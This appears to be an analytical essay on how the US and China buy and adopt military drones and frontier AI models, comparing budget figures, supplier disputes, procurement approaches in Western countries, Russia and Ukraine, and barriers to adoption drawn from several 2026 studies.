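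Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in the Senate's draft of the regular defence budget. That is about a twelfth of the $75 billion request and 0.6 percent of the bill, though other parts of the bill may pay for more drones. The F-35 fighter gets $14 billion.

Congress does not seem to oppose cheap weapons as such. Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026* reports that it provided $15 billion in July 2025 to put them into production. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed a new command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Congress's appropriators do object to paying for weapons with one-off grants, because companies build factories when they expect orders every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for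 the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. That figure covers more than drones, but it suggests that extra money is slow to produce extra weapons.

What the Pentagon would give up is a better test of what it believes. In June it said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if reconciliation failed, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). Reconciliation now looks very unlikely, so the next budget should show whether the Pentagon is willing to make those cuts.

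The same bureaucracy moved quickly on the LUCAS attack drone. Steckler reports that its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have had as few as fifteen employees. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and US forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. But at $35,000 each, the whole contract would buy only about 860 drones, fewer than Iran launched in two days at the start of the war.

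### Renting frontier models

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and predicts that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade. It also tells officials to make new models available within 30 days of public release and to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

The known contracts are small by military standards. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is less than the budget of the Drone Dominance program.

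The Pentagon's lower spending on frontier AI than on drones is weak evidence that AI matters less. AI companies build their clusters mainly for civilian customers, so the military gets the model while paying for only a small share of the computing. Attack drones have no civilian buyers, so the military has to pay for nearly everything.

When armed forces share a supplier with the civilian market, the company or its employees may also object to military uses of its technology. In 2026, Anthropic wanted limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused and banned its products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without those limits, and both then faced criticism and resignations. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

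The ban also gives some indication of how much the best model is worth. The Pentagon could probably replace Anthropic's models easily for much routine work. But the National Security Agency kept using Mythos, and Maven kept using Claude for language work, which suggests that a supplier is hard to replace when its model is unusually good at a task or when the military has already built other software around it.

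Running a model on a closed, classified network gives the military some protection, since the supplier probably cannot switch off that copy remotely. But the copy won't improve unless the supplier keeps sending new versions, and within a few months a rival could have something better. A drone buyer has more choice. When most of the eleven Gauntlet winners fell behind, the Pentagon placed a second order with Neros, the first to finish.

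The two kinds of hardware can compete for the same factories. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders and data-centre companies both want the same Caterpillar engines, which data centres use in their generators.

### What is known of China's programmes

China's military procurement is much harder to observe. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) infers how it works from policy, exercises and public writing. Under a policy it calls military-civil fusion, China has permanent channels for moving civilian AI into military use. The state sets technical standards for the civilian and military sectors and funds AI in peacetime as well as wartime.

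China seems to be pursuing both cheap hardware and frontier models. Its armed forces buy DeepSeek's models and study ways to shrink large ones. In March 2026, a group of unmanned boats practised patrols and interceptions off Zhuhai, but the exercise may have been scripted, so it is weak evidence of how the boats would perform against an enemy. China's manufacturing is easier to judge. Its companies make over 80 percent of the drones sold commercially worldwide, and a Chinese military order would not face the shortage of non-Chinese parts that delayed the Gauntlet winners.

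Chinese military writers also hope to exploit slow American decisions. In the armed forces' newspaper, Wang Ronghui describes "dissipative warfare", in which a force creates disorder faster than its enemy's procedures can resolve it. According to Ruzic, Wang counts human review and certification among the delays to exploit. Wang's articles show what some Chinese officers want, but China's own bureaucracy may be slow in ways outsiders cannot see.

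### Adoption as the source of advantage

Some researchers conclude that how well a force uses its technology matters most in war, so neither cheap hardware nor frontier compute is decisive. Scharre bases this view partly on Britain's lost lead in aircraft carriers and on Biddle's finding that opponents in past land wars were on average under three years apart in technology. American and Chinese AI models are months apart, so if Biddle's pattern still holds, that gap should rarely decide a war.

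This may not hold for AI, which could change more in one year than tanks did in three. Some wars can also be much more unequal than the average.

Steckler draws on two related theories. Horowitz argues that how fast a technology spreads depends on both its cost and how much an organisation has to change to use it. On this theory, a cheap drone could still spread slowly if an army had to reorganise its units to use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain a transformative advantage by spreading a technology widely, whether or not they invented it.

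*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Grossman and Goldman want armed forces to compete for "analytic superiority", the ability to collect data, build models from it and use them while preventing the enemy from doing the same. Their examples go back to the Second World War, when British controllers used a simple rule called the Tizzy angle to direct fighters towards German bombers. The rule raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude. Radar supplied the data, but the controllers needed the rule and the organisation around it to turn that data into interceptions.

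According to Grossman and Goldman, an AI project has to succeed first as a software project, then as a data project, then as a machine-learning project. It can still fail if nobody moves the model out of the laboratory, connects it to a weapon or trains people to use it. If each of these six steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole project succeeds 26 percent of the time. A perfect model would raise that to only 33 percent, while raising the other five steps to 95 percent each would raise it to 62 percent.

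They conclude that a force needs only a model good enough for the job, not the most advanced one. As evidence, they report that small specialised models found some of the same software vulnerabilities as Mythos, but the vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find may be the most valuable. Goldman works at the National Security Agency, whose senior officials fought to keep Mythos, so people inside the agency seem to disagree about how much the best model adds.

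Another of their examples partly supports the case for compute. Google gained a large lead in the 2000s through better ways of storing and processing huge amounts of data, which its competitors could not match until similar tools became freely available. Google used its data well, but it also had computing infrastructure that others lacked.

### Three ways of buying military AI

Ruzic compares the Chinese approach with two others. Western governments try to remove risk before a weapon enters service, through reviews, certification and rules on human control. Their programmes typically take five to ten years and produce excellent equipment in small numbers. Russia accepts more failures and improves its weapons in combat, with manufacturers responding to operators within weeks. In Ukraine, donations reach units in days and programmers work beside the troops. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately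 because such methods depend on a fight for survival that no peacetime army can reproduce.

His main evidence for the Russian approach is the Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets. That rate is hard to trust, but even if only one in ten hit, each hit would cost about $350,000, while many of the targets cost several million dollars.

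Ruzic argues that sanctions forced Russia to make better choices than rich countries do. But the Lancet also used smuggled Nvidia Jetsons and might have been less effective without them, so its success may owe as much to Russia's access to foreign chips as to the way it buys weapons. Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by the cost of each effect on the enemy and how quickly they can be improved, as well as by accuracy and reliability.

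### Carnegie's eight barriers

Steckler's paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, divides the obstacles to military AI into eight groups. He uses autonomous drones as his main example and asks which obstacles would shrink in a major war. The last column of the table summarises his discussion.

| Barrier | Example | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
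| Technical problems | Small drones can't judge a situation as well as a pilot | More research, but no immediate solution |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Much lower |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for the Switchblade | Much lower |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Much lower |
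| Industrial challenges | US factories depend on scarce non-Chinese parts | More money, but factories take time |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout robotic helicopter needed six years of work after its first flight | Lower for cheap drones, less so for complex weapons |
| Integration | During fighting with the Houthis, a warship captain delayed an AI update he did not trust | Still slow |
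| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to strike | Some delay remains |

Cultural inertia can keep an army from dropping a bad idea as well as delay its adoption of a good one. Steckler saw this as an Army aviator. In Iraq in 2006, commanders paired Apache helicopters with drones, and one commander said that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea.

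Some barriers are justified. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent. That may speed up approvals, but soldiers may leave a system unused if they don't trust it, as the warship captain did. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which works because its troops can throw away a cheap drone that fails. But a mistake by an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets could do much more harm.

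### When adoption explains the result

Adoption explains military advantage most convincingly when both sides have similar equipment. Russia and Ukraine use many of the same chips and motors, so differences in training, tactics and the speed of improvement could well decide which side gains more. Russia's early lead in fibre-optic drones is one example. According to the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, some Ukrainian leaders resisted these drones because they seemed low-tech.

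Organisation explains much less when one side lacks the hardware. Better organisation would not have given Iran stealth aircraft, and it cannot produce the motors the Gauntlet winners are missing. Grossman and Goldman's favourite modern example, software that locks on to a patch of pixels, also depended on hardware. Expensive weapons have used the technique since the 1970s. Ukraine adopted it quickly, but could put it on thousands of small drones only because cameras and processors had become cheap.

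A simple rule captures how the two depend on each other:

usable drones = the smaller of drones delivered and drones that trained crews can operate

Suppose an army has 13,000 drones and enough crews to operate 50,000. More crew training won't help until more drones arrive. If the army later has 200,000 drones but the same crews, more factories won't help. Better autonomy could let each crew operate more drones, but then factory output would matter more again.

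The same reasoning applies to frontier models. A headquarters needs both AI agents and well-trained staff, and enough computing for 1,000 agents adds little if the staff can check the work of only 50. The Pentagon's problem with drones in 2026 was hardware. It already had access to some of the world's best language models, so its own procedures and its relations with suppliers were more likely to limit its use of them.

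Some of these limits also take longer to remove than others. A government at war can cancel a review in a day, but Steckler doubts that it could quickly replace Chinese components or redesign its units and supply lines around drones. Even training on a familiar weapon is slow. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could use them consistently. Peacetime money therefore does the most good when spent on parts factories and large exercises, which a government cannot set up in the first weeks of a war.
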